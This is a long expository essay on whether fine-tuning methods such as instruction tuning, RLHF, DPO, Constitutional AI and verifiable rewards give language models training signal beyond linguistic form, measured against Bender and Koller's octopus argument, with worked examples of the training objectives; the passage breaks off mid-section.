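# Whether instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback take language models beyond linguistic form

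## The claim that meaning cannot be learned from form

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Programs built on such models now answer questions, write software and hold long conversations, and since about 2020 linguists, philosophers and computer scientists have argued over whether any of this involves understanding. The best-known argument against understanding is by Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University. Their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) argued that a system trained only to predict strings of text cannot learn what the strings mean, however large it grows.

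The paper grew out of arguments on Twitter. In an oral history of the field for Quanta Magazine (2025), Bender said that she kept having the same argument with people who insisted that language models really do understand, and that Koller suggested a peer-reviewed version to end it. She added that it did not. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the field as deeply divided and presents the sceptical case through Bender and Koller's thought experiment.

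Bender and Koller wrote about BERT, a Google model from 2018, and GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Current assistants also learn from written demonstrations, people's preferences and the results of tasks. Whether this extra training changes Bender and Koller's conclusion depends on what their argument assumes.

### Form, intent and conventional meaning

Bender and Koller use "form" to mean any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page, the bytes of a text file, or the movements of a speaker's mouth or a signer's hands. They treat meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, and they define two such relations.

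The first starts from the purposes for which people talk. A speaker wants to inform someone, or to get something done, or just to be sociable, and what the speaker wants to achieve with an utterance is its communicative intent. With E for the set of expressions and I for the set of intents, meaning is the relation

M ⊆ E × I

that is, a set of pairs (e, i), each of which joins an expression e to an intent i that people can use e to evoke. To understand an expression is to retrieve i given e. Intents are about something outside language. "Open the window!" concerns a window, though the subject can equally be a bank account, a file system or a world that exists only in the speaker's imagination. Intent is also different from truth, because speakers can be mistaken or can lie, and the listener who works out what a liar is trying to convey has understood the lie perfectly well.

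The second relation concerns conventional meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays constant across contexts. A language such as English has a relation C ⊆ E × S, which pairs expressions with their conventional meanings s. Linguists disagree about what sort of object s is, and Bender and Koller take no side. They require only that s have an interpretation, such as a way to test whether a sentence is true in a model of the world, so C also connects expressions to something outside language.

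In conversation, a speaker with intent i picks an expression whose conventional meaning suits it. The listener reconstructs that meaning, then infers i from the situation and from guesses about the speaker's state of mind. Bender and Koller borrow an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark: "The photographer asked me to do a Napoleon for the camera." By convention, "Napoleon" refers to a French emperor, and the listener has to infer that the speaker means a pose with a hand tucked inside a coat. A learner could therefore know C very well and still fail to understand language as the definition requires.

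This standard is fairly strict, and it does not address some related questions. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes whether a model understands expressions from whether its internal states represent anything in the world, but grants that the thought experiment below raises problems for claims of either kind.

### The argument in steps

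Bender and Koller argue in prose, but the reasoning goes into five steps without much loss:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something that is not language.
2. A learner can acquire such a relation only if its training data carry enough signal about the side that is not language.
3. Linguistic form on its own does not carry enough of that signal.
4. A language model's training data contain nothing but linguistic form. (This is the form-only premise.)
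5. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning, either as M or as C.

Most of the published disagreement is about the third step. Bender and Koller support it partly with an older puzzle from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who observed that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, since every definition leads only to more Chinese. They also cite findings that infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker but not from Mandarin television, and that toddlers learn a word better when the adult saying it is attending to the same object as they are. These findings are good evidence about children but weaker support for the third step, because television pairs speech with pictures and so supplies more than form. The infants who watched it lacked a person to interact with.

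Bender and Koller argue that the amount of text makes no difference. Speakers constantly form new intents about their changing lives, so a learner without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of stimulus and response. This argument assumes that the only alternative to learning meaning is memorising. A critic will say that text has a great deal of structure because the world it describes has structure, and that a learner might extract the world's structure from the text. Bender and Koller partly concede this by accepting that whatever a model learns from text is a "reflection" of the speakers' intents, but they deny that a reflection is enough.

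The form-only premise has a different status. Bender and Koller define a language model as any system trained only on string prediction, which makes the premise true by definition of everything they call a language model. Nothing in it concerns the architecture of the network or the number of its parameters. It also means that when a system has had some other kind of training, and that training supplies more than form, the argument does not reach it. Such a system might understand or might not; the argument would have nothing to say either way. (Bender and Koller themselves exempt some systems trained on other tasks.)

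### The octopus test

Bender and Koller illustrate the third step with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot visit or observe the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies to A with great accuracy. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Bender and Koller ask whether A will notice.

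At first A wants only small talk, and O can provide it. Messages about a pleasant evening are mainly social, and a reply only has to fit the earlier messages. Good predictions about form can therefore sustain a conversation that doesn't require O to connect words to things in the world.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one, and asks how it went. O does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it could not build the device even if it had the materials. It may notice that these words appear in the same contexts as "mango" and "nail", remember that B used to answer messages about nails with praise, and reply "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied. Bender and Koller conclude that O has no way to connect the words to the things they refer to, and that the reply seems meaningful only because A supplies a meaning for it.

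Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs O for a way to turn them into a weapon. Stock replies no longer help, because the task requires an accurate mapping between words and real objects, which O lacks. Bender and Koller write that O would fail the Turing test at this point. The test is Alan Turing's proposal that a machine may be said to think if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. The prediction is that a system that lacks meaning will sooner or later behave differently from one that has it.

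The bear scenario is an imperfect test of understanding, though. Bender and Koller note in passing that the emergency also calls for reasoning and creative thinking, so a failure could come from a lack of either. Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, add that many people might have no good answer for A, and that a model could find advice about sticks and bears in ordinary web text. In their view, such tests provide inductive evidence about understanding but never define it. If they are right, neither passing nor failing the test would prove whether a system understands.

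Bender and Koller also offer narrower versions, one with Java code and one with photographs. In the second, a model learns from English text and many unlabelled photographs, with nothing to connect the two. Someone then shows it a picture and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. They call this test ridiculous and say its unfairness shows what the training lacks, which is a link between words and pictures.

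Later work suggests that the link between words and images may be partly recoverable. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that language models' word vectors map precisely onto vision models' image vectors. The paper argues that an octopus with its own image vectors could find the transformation from one space to the other and so picture a coconut without ever having seen one. A defender of the 2020 argument can answer that this octopus has pictures as well as form, but so did the learner in Bender and Koller's example, which they expected to fail. If a learner can find the mapping without any matched pairs of word and image, the third step is wrong at least for that case.

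Bender and Koller saw a threat of this kind in machine translation. Some systems learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no sentence paired with its translation. Bender and Koller wrote that if these systems ever matched those trained on paired sentences, the result would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation does not require understanding. This exception protects their argument but makes it harder to say what observation would count against it.

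### Predictions that failed

In their 2020 paper, Bender and Koller ran a small test of their prediction on GPT-2. Prompted with the bear and the sticks, GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" They also tried a more careful prompt, in which a survivalist answers a man named Robinson. One reply advised punching the bear and running to the store, and another advised placing the sticks over one's head. Bender and Koller then asked GPT-2 to continue "Three plus five equals". Of five continuations, four gave a number (seven, six, ten and five) and one turned into a story. They concluded that the sum was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM".

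That last claim has proved wrong. In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, Guerzhoy (2024) points to small models that learned to add integers. He argues that Bender and Koller neglected the possibility that a learner biased towards simple explanations may settle on a model of the data that matches the world the data describe. He compares this to astronomers working out how the planets move without being able to touch them. However, the astronomers knew they were looking at lights in the sky, while O knows less than that about the cable. The failed prediction still matters because Bender and Koller had described arithmetic as an external world into which language needs interpreting, so they cannot easily reclassify it as a mere game with forms.

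GPT-3, a much larger model that OpenAI released in June 2020, had surprised sceptics before that. The Stanford linguist Christopher Potts recalled to Quanta Magazine that he tried to expose it as "a party trick" with some logic questions, kept failing, and had to admit this to his research group. Present-day assistants answer questions like the catapult one plausibly, with a list of parts and a sensible order of assembly, and they do not tell a person being chased by a bear that they will not get away with it. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) takes this kind of performance, including a reported pass on the Turing test, as sufficient evidence for the claim in its title.

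Bender has not changed her view, and her premises do not require her to. Her lecture slides *ChatGP-why* (Bender, 2023) apply the same definitions and the same octopus thought experiment to ChatGPT, and add a version with a human learner. She asks whether a person could learn Thai alone in the National Library of Thailand, with unlimited time and food, if someone had removed every document that contains a picture or a word in another script. According to Bender, the only strategies that work bring in information from outside, such as spotting the translation of a book the person already knows. This version has no equivalent of the bear attack that exposes the octopus. The dispute is now much more about the principle in the third step than about what models will fail to do.

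### Stochastic parrots

A second paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), brought the criticism to a far wider public. It began when Timnit Gebru, then an AI ethics researcher at Google, asked Bender whether she knew of work on the drawbacks of ever larger language models. The paper deals mostly with energy use, unexamined training data, bias and misdirected research. On meaning, it restates the premise that language models are trained only on form and cites the 2020 paper for the rest of the argument. But it adds a claim about the producer of a text, whereas the 2020 paper was mainly about whether a learner can understand other people's words.

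"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" says that text from a language model "is not grounded in communicative intent", nor in any model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. The paper's reasons are that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and that the machine has no ability to do so. The first reason might no longer hold if the training changed, but it isn't obvious that new data would affect the second, which is about the kind of thing the machine is.

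Bender and colleagues argue that when nobody meant anything by a text, its apparent coherence comes from the reader. People interpret a stranger's words by building a rough picture of who the stranger is, what they both know and what the stranger wants. Out of habit, they do the same with machine output, and so give it a meaning that the process behind the text did not. Everyone who uses a chatbot reads its output generously, as A reads the octopus's messages. Bender and colleagues call such a system a "stochastic parrot" because, in their view, it haphazardly stitches together forms from its training data, using probabilities and without reference to meaning.

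"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" says in a footnote that building a language model into a larger system that steers it towards certain topics or styles is not the same as giving it communicative intent. The paper proposes telling the two apart by asking whether the system, or the organization that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. This criterion is odd in one respect, because a company could accept liability for its chatbot's answers without changing anything inside the chatbot.

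### From base model to assistant

GPT-2 and GPT-3 were base models, trained only to predict text. To turn a base model into an assistant, developers first train it on written examples of instructions and good responses (instruction tuning). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people then compare pairs of responses, a second model learns from those comparisons to score new responses, and the assistant is trained to produce responses that score well. Many developers also reward results that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests or a correct sum. The difference in use is large. *Large language models have learned to use language* calls base models "lousy conversationalists" and remarks that the public ignored GPT-3 but was "blown away" by ChatGPT, its fine-tuned version.

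Bender and Koller's claim was about systems trained on form alone, so an assistant's success with the catapult does not by itself refute it. Their argument also doesn't establish anything about an assistant unless someone shows that the assistant was trained only on form. A demonstration written by a contractor looks like more text, but a preference comes from a person who read two answers and wanted something from them, and a test result depends on what a program did when it ran. If these signals go beyond form, they might help a model recover what speakers intend, which is how the 2020 paper defines understanding. They might also give the model intents of its own, which the 2021 paper says it lacks, or internal states whose function depends on how the world is. A model could recover speakers' intents without having its own, just as an interpreter can convey a speaker's point without wanting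 to make it.

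## What each stage of fine-tuning adds to the text

In pretraining, developers cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the model's parameters so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. For a text with tokens y₁ to y_T, training reduces the loss

L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where π(yₜ | …) is the probability that the model gave to the token at position t. Fine-tuning either feeds new text into this formula or replaces it with a formula that depends on someone's, or something's, verdict on a response.

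Most later recipes build on InstructGPT's, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 that came out shortly before ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT's data in enough detail to show who contributed what. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), covers the changes developers have made since, up to the technical reports of 2026.

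### Demonstrations

Instruction tuning keeps the pretraining loss and changes the text. Each example has a prompt x and a response y, and the loss becomes

L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

with the sum running over the tokens of the response only. As Lambert explains, developers mask the prompt so that the model learns to write answers and does not learn to predict questions. They also add special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. In his illustration, a base model that receives "What is the capital of France?" may carry on with the same question about Germany and Italy, while an instruction-tuned model answers that it is Paris.

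For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote responses to roughly 13,000 prompts. They had also written most of the prompts, because few users of the original GPT-3 phrased their requests as instructions. The rest came from OpenAI's customers. For these, a contractor had to infer from the words alone what the customer wanted and write a response that would satisfy the request, but could skip the prompt if the task was very unclear. The model received the finished response, but not the contractor's guesses about the customer or anything the contractor had looked up.

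These demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens for the contractors' own prompts and 88 for the customers'. They total about 620,000 tokens, including the part that OpenAI held back for validation, which is roughly the length of a handful of novels. A web forum can contain the same sentences, but there a question may be followed by an answer, a joke, an advertisement or more questions. In this dataset, every instruction is followed by a response that someone wrote to satisfy it.

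Other models now often write the example responses used in fine-tuning. Lambert describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, on about a million examples, most of them written by other models. He judges that strong models now write better responses at scale than most people can, except on some of the hardest problems. People still write many of the prompts, which determine which tasks the model is trained on.

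### Comparisons and the reward model

A demonstration shows the model one good answer, but not how much worse a different answer would have been. RLHF addresses this by having people compare answers, which they usually find easier than writing a good one themselves.

InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Models had written the responses, so the contractors added only the rankings. Most of these prompts came from customers, and the contractors labelled about 8% of them ambiguous. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who only reads a prompt may misjudge what its author intended.

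The written instructions for raters in InstructGPT's final evaluations were fairly specific. According to an excerpt in the paper, a helpful response follows the user's intention, which includes answering the question the user meant to ask even if they worded it wrongly, and does not automatically take "football" to mean the American game. A truthful response contains accurate information and corrects the premise when a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. In these evaluations, truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more than helpfulness. The contractors who labelled the training data put helpfulness first, so InstructGPT was trained on somewhat different priorities from the ones OpenAI used to judge it.

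A reward model turns these rankings into scores. It is a language model whose last layer the developers have replaced, so that it takes a prompt and a response and produces a single number r. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

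Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair it reduces

L = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

Suppose someone asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mount Everest. A base model gives the answer "100 °C" (A) a probability of 0.6 and the answer "about 70 °C" (B) a probability of 0.4. B is correct, because the air pressure on the summit is much lower than at sea level, where water boils at 100 °C. A rater looks up a table of boiling points by altitude and prefers B. If the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 2, it predicts a preference for B with probability σ(2), or about 0.88.

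The difference of 2 between the rewards for A and B is the logarithm of the odds that a rater will choose B over A, which makes those odds about 7.4 to 1. It does not measure how true B is or how far A is from the right temperature. If every rater preferred B every time, the best-fitting difference would be infinite, and only the limits of training would keep it finite. Because adding the same constant to both rewards does not change the odds, Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point, and they set it so that the contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average.

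Real raters often disagree. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Separately, Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of the contractors. The models predicted the remaining contractors' choices about 70% of the time, compared with 72% for the contractors they were trained on. The reward models had therefore learned mostly preferences that the contractors shared, though OpenAI had screened and instructed these contractors.

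### Training towards the reward

In the next step, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. For InstructGPT, the only new human input at this step was about 31,000 customer prompts. The assistant wrote the responses, and the reward model, rather than human labelers, scored them.

A reward model is accurate only for text resembling what it has learned from, and an assistant that chased the score alone could drift far away from such text. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model π_ref, which is usually the instruction-tuned model from the first step. The assistant's probabilities π should maximize

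E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the assistant's responses. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the same responses. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses and grows as those probabilities diverge. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

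This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take over from earlier work. Define a new distribution

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. With a little algebra the objective turns into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Nothing in the first term depends on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best the assistant can do is to match π* exactly. In other words, the optimum is proportional to the old probability times exp(r/β).

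In the Everest example, let the base model be the reference and β be 1. The answer "100 °C" has weight 0.6 · e⁰ = 0.6, and "about 70 °C" has weight 0.4 · e² ≈ 2.96. Dividing by the total of 3.56 gives probabilities of 0.17 and 0.83. An unchanged model would have an average reward of 0.8 and no penalty. A model that always answered "about 70 °C" would have a reward of 2 and a penalty of 0.92, for a net 1.08. The optimum has an average reward of 1.66 and a penalty of 0.39, for a net 1.27. The wrong answer retains some probability at the optimum because removing the last of it would increase the divergence penalty more than the reward.

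With β at 0.5, the second answer's probability would rise to 0.97. InstructGPT was trained with β at 0.02, where a reward gap of 2 would multiply the odds by e¹⁰⁰. A finite training run may end far from this optimum, so the formula describes the direction of training better than its end point.

RLHF selects among answers the model can already produce, because the reward multiplies probabilities that the reference model already assigns. The reference model gave "About 70 °C" a probability of 0.4, and training on the feedback made it more likely. If that probability had been one in a trillion, the model would practically never have produced the answer for the reward model to score. Demonstrations don't have this limitation, since a contractor can write an answer that the model would never have come up with. Lambert describes much of fine-tuning as eliciting abilities the model already gained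 in pretraining, though he thinks this description fits light recipes better than the long reinforcement learning runs of recent frontier models.

The formula also treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for all of them. Feedback about Everest can therefore improve or worsen the answer about Denver.

### What a comparison carries

A rater's choice between two answers has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information, and less if one outcome is more likely. If the rater has an 88% chance of preferring one particular answer, the choice carries about 0.53 bits on average. A strict ranking of nine answers carries up to 18.5 bits, since nine items have 362,880 possible orders. Even if InstructGPT's contractors had ranked nine answers for every training prompt at this stage, all their rankings would have fitted into 80 kilobytes.

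Training on comparisons had a large effect for the little information it added. Raters preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Demonstrations contributed to that result too, but training on comparisons improved the ratings further. A few bits can change the output this much when the model already distinguishes the alternatives and only has to learn which one people want.

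Raters usually know far more than one bit about the responses they compare. Ouyang and colleagues had them grade each response from 1 to 7 and record whether it made up facts or gave harmful advice, but the reward model's loss uses only the order of the responses, and the developers dropped ties. In early work at Anthropic that Lambert describes, raters expressed their preference on an eight-point scale, which the developers then reduced to a binary label. Spoken or written reasons are also lost. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training with language feedback, gives the example of a judgement that one response is better because it covers an edge case. In the training data, this becomes a preference pair without the reason. Other methods keep the reason by training on a full written critique together with the revised answer.

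The training record for the Everest example consists of the question, the chosen answer "about 70 °C" and the rejected answer "100 °C". It leaves out the altitude, the air pressure and the table. A rater who tossed a coin, or who liked the cautious "about", could have produced the same record. Lambert points out that "chosen" only means better than the alternative, not correct. If the two answers had been 100 °C and 90 °C, the careful rater would presumably have chosen 90 °C as the smaller error, and the reward model would have learned to score it higher.

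The reward model has no access to the table either, because its only input is the text of the prompt and the response. It has to predict the raters' choices from features of that text, and a single pair is consistent with many explanations. The preferred answer may have won because its temperature suits the altitude, because its number is lower, or because it contains "about". A large set of comparisons about different mountains, from raters who checked every time, would favour the first explanation. Comparisons from raters who did not check, or who were misled by a confident tone, could favour another.

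The new element at this stage is where the label comes from. Someone measured boiling points or calculated them from measured pressures, and the rater relied on the result to reach a verdict. Plenty of pretraining text has a similar history, since people write about boiling points after measuring them, but its writers were not responding to anything this model had produced. The rater checks the model's own answer, and would have reached the opposite verdict if water on Everest boiled at 100 °C. Whether this difference makes the label more than form is a further question.

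### Direct preference optimization

Developers can use the same comparisons without training a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the optimum above and solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward term is Z(x), since computing it would require a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that involves only the assistant and the reference model:

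L = −log σ( β log(π(y_chosen | x)/π_ref(y_chosen | x)) − β log(π(y_rejected | x)/π_ref(y_rejected | x)) )

This method, called direct preference optimization (DPO), has the same solution, as the Everest example shows. The probability of the chosen answer rose from 0.4 to 0.83, a log ratio of 0.73, and that of the rejected answer fell from 0.6 to 0.17, a log ratio of −1.27. The difference between the two log ratios is 2, which equals the earlier reward gap.

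DPO uses the same kind of information as RLHF, at most one bit for each pair of responses, but in its basic form the assistant learns from a fixed set of pairs, which other models may have written, and does not write new responses during training. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as RLHF. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning had a small advantage in several later comparisons, though many developers still use DPO because it is much simpler.

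One of its weaknesses is that it can raise the probability of answers no rater has seen. Widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses is enough to lower the loss, and in practice the probabilities of both often fall, with the rejected one falling further. The lost probability shifts to other responses. In the Everest case, some of it might go to "about 85 °C", about which the raters expressed no preference.

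### Labels from other models

The rater can also be a model. The earliest large-scale example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022 and uses for its Claude models. Lambert describes two procedures that both start from a list of human-written principles.

The first stage produces demonstrations. A model answers a prompt and then receives one of the principles, such as a question about whether the answer encourages violence. It uses the principle to criticize and revise its answer, then repeats the process with other principles. The developers then fine-tune the model on the final versions.

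The second procedure produces comparisons. A feedback model receives a prompt, one or more principles and two answers marked A and B, and picks the answer that better fits the principles. Early versions compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. More recent versions usually write out their reasoning before they choose. A reward model is then trained on these comparisons in the usual way.

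When a model provides the feedback, people supply only the principles and the prompts, and the rest of the judgement depends on what the feedback model has already learned. A principle that favours the more truthful answer doesn't include the boiling point of water on Everest. Unless the feedback model can look that up, it has to rely on its training, and if it leans towards 100 °C as the base model does, it may reward the mistake. It may still judge answers better than it writes them, since seeing "about 70 °C" next to "100 °C" could be enough to make it take altitude into account.

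Developers have strong reasons to accept this. According to Lambert, a comparison costs a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from a model. As a rule of thumb, he says, human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while model labels are consistent but more biased. For example, models tend to prefer their own writing.

Some recent datasets don't use a judge to compare the responses in each pair. For Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the chosen responses came from a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a version with 0.6 billion. The label therefore records which model wrote the response. It is sensible to assume that the larger model usually writes the better answer, but if it had given 100 °C and the smaller one 70 °C, 100 °C would still have been labelled as the chosen answer.

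A newer technique gives the judging model a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular prompt. In an example that Lambert reproduces, the prompt asks a museum curator for five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. The rubric requires exactly five, each from a different culture and period, and adds softer criteria such as clear and engaging language. This makes the verdict more specific and lets developers see which criterion a response failed. The judge still works mainly from text, and it can count the artifacts more easily than it can establish whether they exist.

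### Verifiable rewards

Where a program can check the response, developers drop the reward model and use

r(x, y) = 1 if the response passes the check, and 0 if it does not

in the same kind of objective, with or without the KL penalty. An answer key for the Everest question could accept anything within a few degrees of 70 °C. With β at 1, a reward of 1 instead of 2 would raise the second answer from 0.4 to 0.64.

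Like a comparison, a pass or fail carries at most one bit, but a program assigns it. With an answer key, a person decides the correct answer once, and the program can then mark any number of attempts. With code, a person writes the tests, but the result also depends on what happens when the code runs, which that person may not have foreseen. Some checks concern only the text itself. Lambert gives the example of an instruction to write a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, and a program can check the first letters without any information about goldfish.

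Tülu 3's developers coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" but used the method on only about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model that made the method famous soon afterwards, went through much longer runs on reasoning problems. Its developers then had the model generate new solutions, kept the good ones as demonstrations, and finished with a round of training that combined verifiable rewards with reward models for general preferences. According to Lambert, all of this took only about 5% of the computing used for pretraining, and the share has grown quickly since.

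### Recipes in 2026

Developers no longer follow InstructGPT's three steps in order. Lambert describes a pattern in which they first train several specialist models, such as for mathematics or programming, each with its own demonstrations and a long period of reinforcement learning. They then combine the skills in one assistant through a form of distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was distilled from nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 from more than ten. Practice varies, and Zhipu AI's GLM-5 went through three stages of reinforcement learning before distillation.

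In this kind of distillation the assistant writes a response, and a teacher assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at every position. Training reduces the KL divergence between the assistant's probabilities and the teacher's. For a given token the signal is in effect

log π_teacher(yₜ | …) − log π(yₜ | …)

which is positive where the teacher finds the token more likely than the assistant does. This is much richer than one bit per response, because the assistant gets a graded correction for every token it writes. But it comes from a model, and any test result or human judgement behind it reached the teacher at an earlier stage. If a rater with a table of boiling points influenced the teacher, the assistant can inherit the correction without anyone having checked the assistant's own answer.

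It is hard to tell how much of a current assistant's training comes from people who checked something. Lambert notes that the leading companies do not publish their full training recipes, and that as of 2026 no developer of an open model has released its complete human preference data with an account of how it collected them. He also reports that companies still consider such data a competitive advantage, even though models now write most of the demonstrations.

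## Whether the 2020 argument covers fine-tuned systems

When Bender and Koller wrote their paper, InstructGPT and ChatGPT did not exist. There is a short argument that their conclusion does not apply to such systems:

1. The 2020 conclusion concerns systems that learn only by predicting strings.
2. Assistants learn from more than that.
3. Therefore the 2020 conclusion does not cover assistants.

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg made this scope argument in *Some remarks on Large Language Models* (2023), within weeks of ChatGPT's release. To the common complaint that nothing meaningful can be learned from form alone, he answers, "But it is not trained only on form".

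The first premise is easy to support from the 2020 paper. The second is harder to support, partly because "more" could mean a different training task or different data.

### What Bender and Koller exempted

Bender and Koller consider a system that uses BERT's word vectors as a component and is then trained on another task, such as answering questions about a passage. They write that "our arguments do not apply to such scenarios", because reading comprehension data specify semantic relations between pieces of text, and a sufficiently sophisticated model might learn some aspects of meaning from them. They add that information in the pretrained component might help with this, though it is not itself meaning. This description fits an assistant fairly well, since an assistant is also a pretrained model with further training on something else.

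Bender and Koller are also open to training on records of interaction. One of their examples is a collection of dialogues annotated for whether the communication succeeded, including low-level signs such as a person's stress or eye movements. They say such data contain a signal about when a form has been used felicitously.

Bender and Koller discuss other exemptions in their replies to objections. In an entailment dataset, each example has two pieces of text and a label such as "entailed", meaning that the first implies the second. With GPT-2, developers added "tl;dr" (short for "too long; didn't read") to the end of a text to make the model summarize it. Bender and Koller accept that one could say the system has learned to find instances of a relation without understanding the text. They also accept that one could say declaring what the label or cue stands for "provides a training signal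 that goes beyond pure form", and they don't choose between the two views.

All of these additions can be stored as text. The label "entailed" is a word, and a reading comprehension answer is usually a phrase. Bender and Koller therefore cannot dismiss preference data just because the data are stored as text. The additions seem to differ from ordinary text in that someone worked out what the texts meant before adding the label, and that the label stands for the same relation in every example.

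The exemptions also help with the ambiguity in the second premise. Bender and Koller define a language model by its task, but they base their conclusion on the fact that this task uses only form as training data. A network that learns to count the letter "e" on a page is not a language model by their definition, but nobody would expect it to learn what the page means. Changing the training objective is therefore not enough to exempt a system from the argument. The scope argument works only if the assistant's training data contains something besides form, and whether it does may depend on the kind of training.

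### Demonstrations

Instruction tuning keeps the pretraining task, so anything it adds has to be in the examples. Goldberg thinks that it does add something. Annotators write "please summarize this text", followed by a text and a summary, and they do so many times. The word "summarize" always comes at the beginning and always accompanies the same activity. According to Goldberg, this ties the word to the human concept of a summary and helps the model learn what a user who asks for one intends. (He describes his explanation as hand-waving.)

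The octopus story is a problem for this view. The octopus learned from A's messages and the replies of B, who understood A and was trying to answer her. A contractor who reads a customer's request and writes a suitable response does the same thing as B. If an unlimited supply of B's replies is only form, it is hard to see why 13,000 demonstrations would be anything else. The demonstrations are tidier than B's replies and probably easier to learn from, but Bender and Koller's claim is not about ease of learning.

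Some of the demonstrations are also a poor record of what people want. Bender and Koller complain that crowdsourced question sets don't contain questions "that any particular person really wanted to ask". InstructGPT's contractors made up most of the instructions they answered, so those responses couldn't reveal a customer's intent. When another model writes the response, as is now common, no person has interpreted the request.

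The case for demonstrations is strongest for words that describe things one can do to a text. A reader who commented on Goldberg's essay was half convinced that a model could ground "summarise", "translate" and "paraphrase" this way, but asked about "floor", "chair" and "dog". For an instruction such as "put this in capitals", the training example contains both the words and everything they are about. Summarising is less straightforward because a summary has to preserve the original text's meaning, which Bender and Koller would say the model cannot access. Demonstrations are therefore a borderline case, much like "tl;dr", and Bender and Koller could reasonably still call them form.

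### Human comparisons

Preference comparisons have a better claim to fall outside the 2020 argument. Bender and Koller say the octopus fails because it lacks "a means of hypothesizing and testing the underlying communicative intents". Bender repeated this in 2023, saying that learning the meaning relation requires access to the outside world so that the learner can form and test such hypotheses. In RLHF, the model produces responses and a person who has read the request judges which is better. This is a test of sorts, though the model gets no explanation of the result.

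Suppose A could signal to O after each reply whether the advice had worked. O suggests a longer rope for the catapult, A tries it, and the coconut lands in the sea. The signal now depends on what happened to the rope and coconut, and on what A wanted the catapult to do. O still receives only marks on a cable, but unlike the original octopus, it can get a different signal for a wrong guess about A's purpose than for a right one.

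Real comparisons are weaker than this. The rater normally hasn't tried the advice and usually isn't the person who asked for it, so the choice reflects how the response reads to a stranger. The label "preferred" is also vaguer than "entailed", which names one relation. A preferred response can be more accurate, more polite or simply longer.

Even so, it would be odd for Bender and Koller to exempt a dialogue corpus that records success but not human comparisons of responses. In both cases, someone who understands the language judges whether a particular use of it succeeded. By the 2020 paper's standards, human comparisons therefore go beyond form, at least where raters read both responses and judged them against the request. A vague label makes the signal harder to use, but the judgement behind it is still about more than strings.

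### Comparisons written by models

When a model judges the answers, the labels might be more like entailment labels, because the developers can tell the model which relation to look for. For example, if the principle is to choose the less violent of two answers, the label has a narrower meaning than "preferred".

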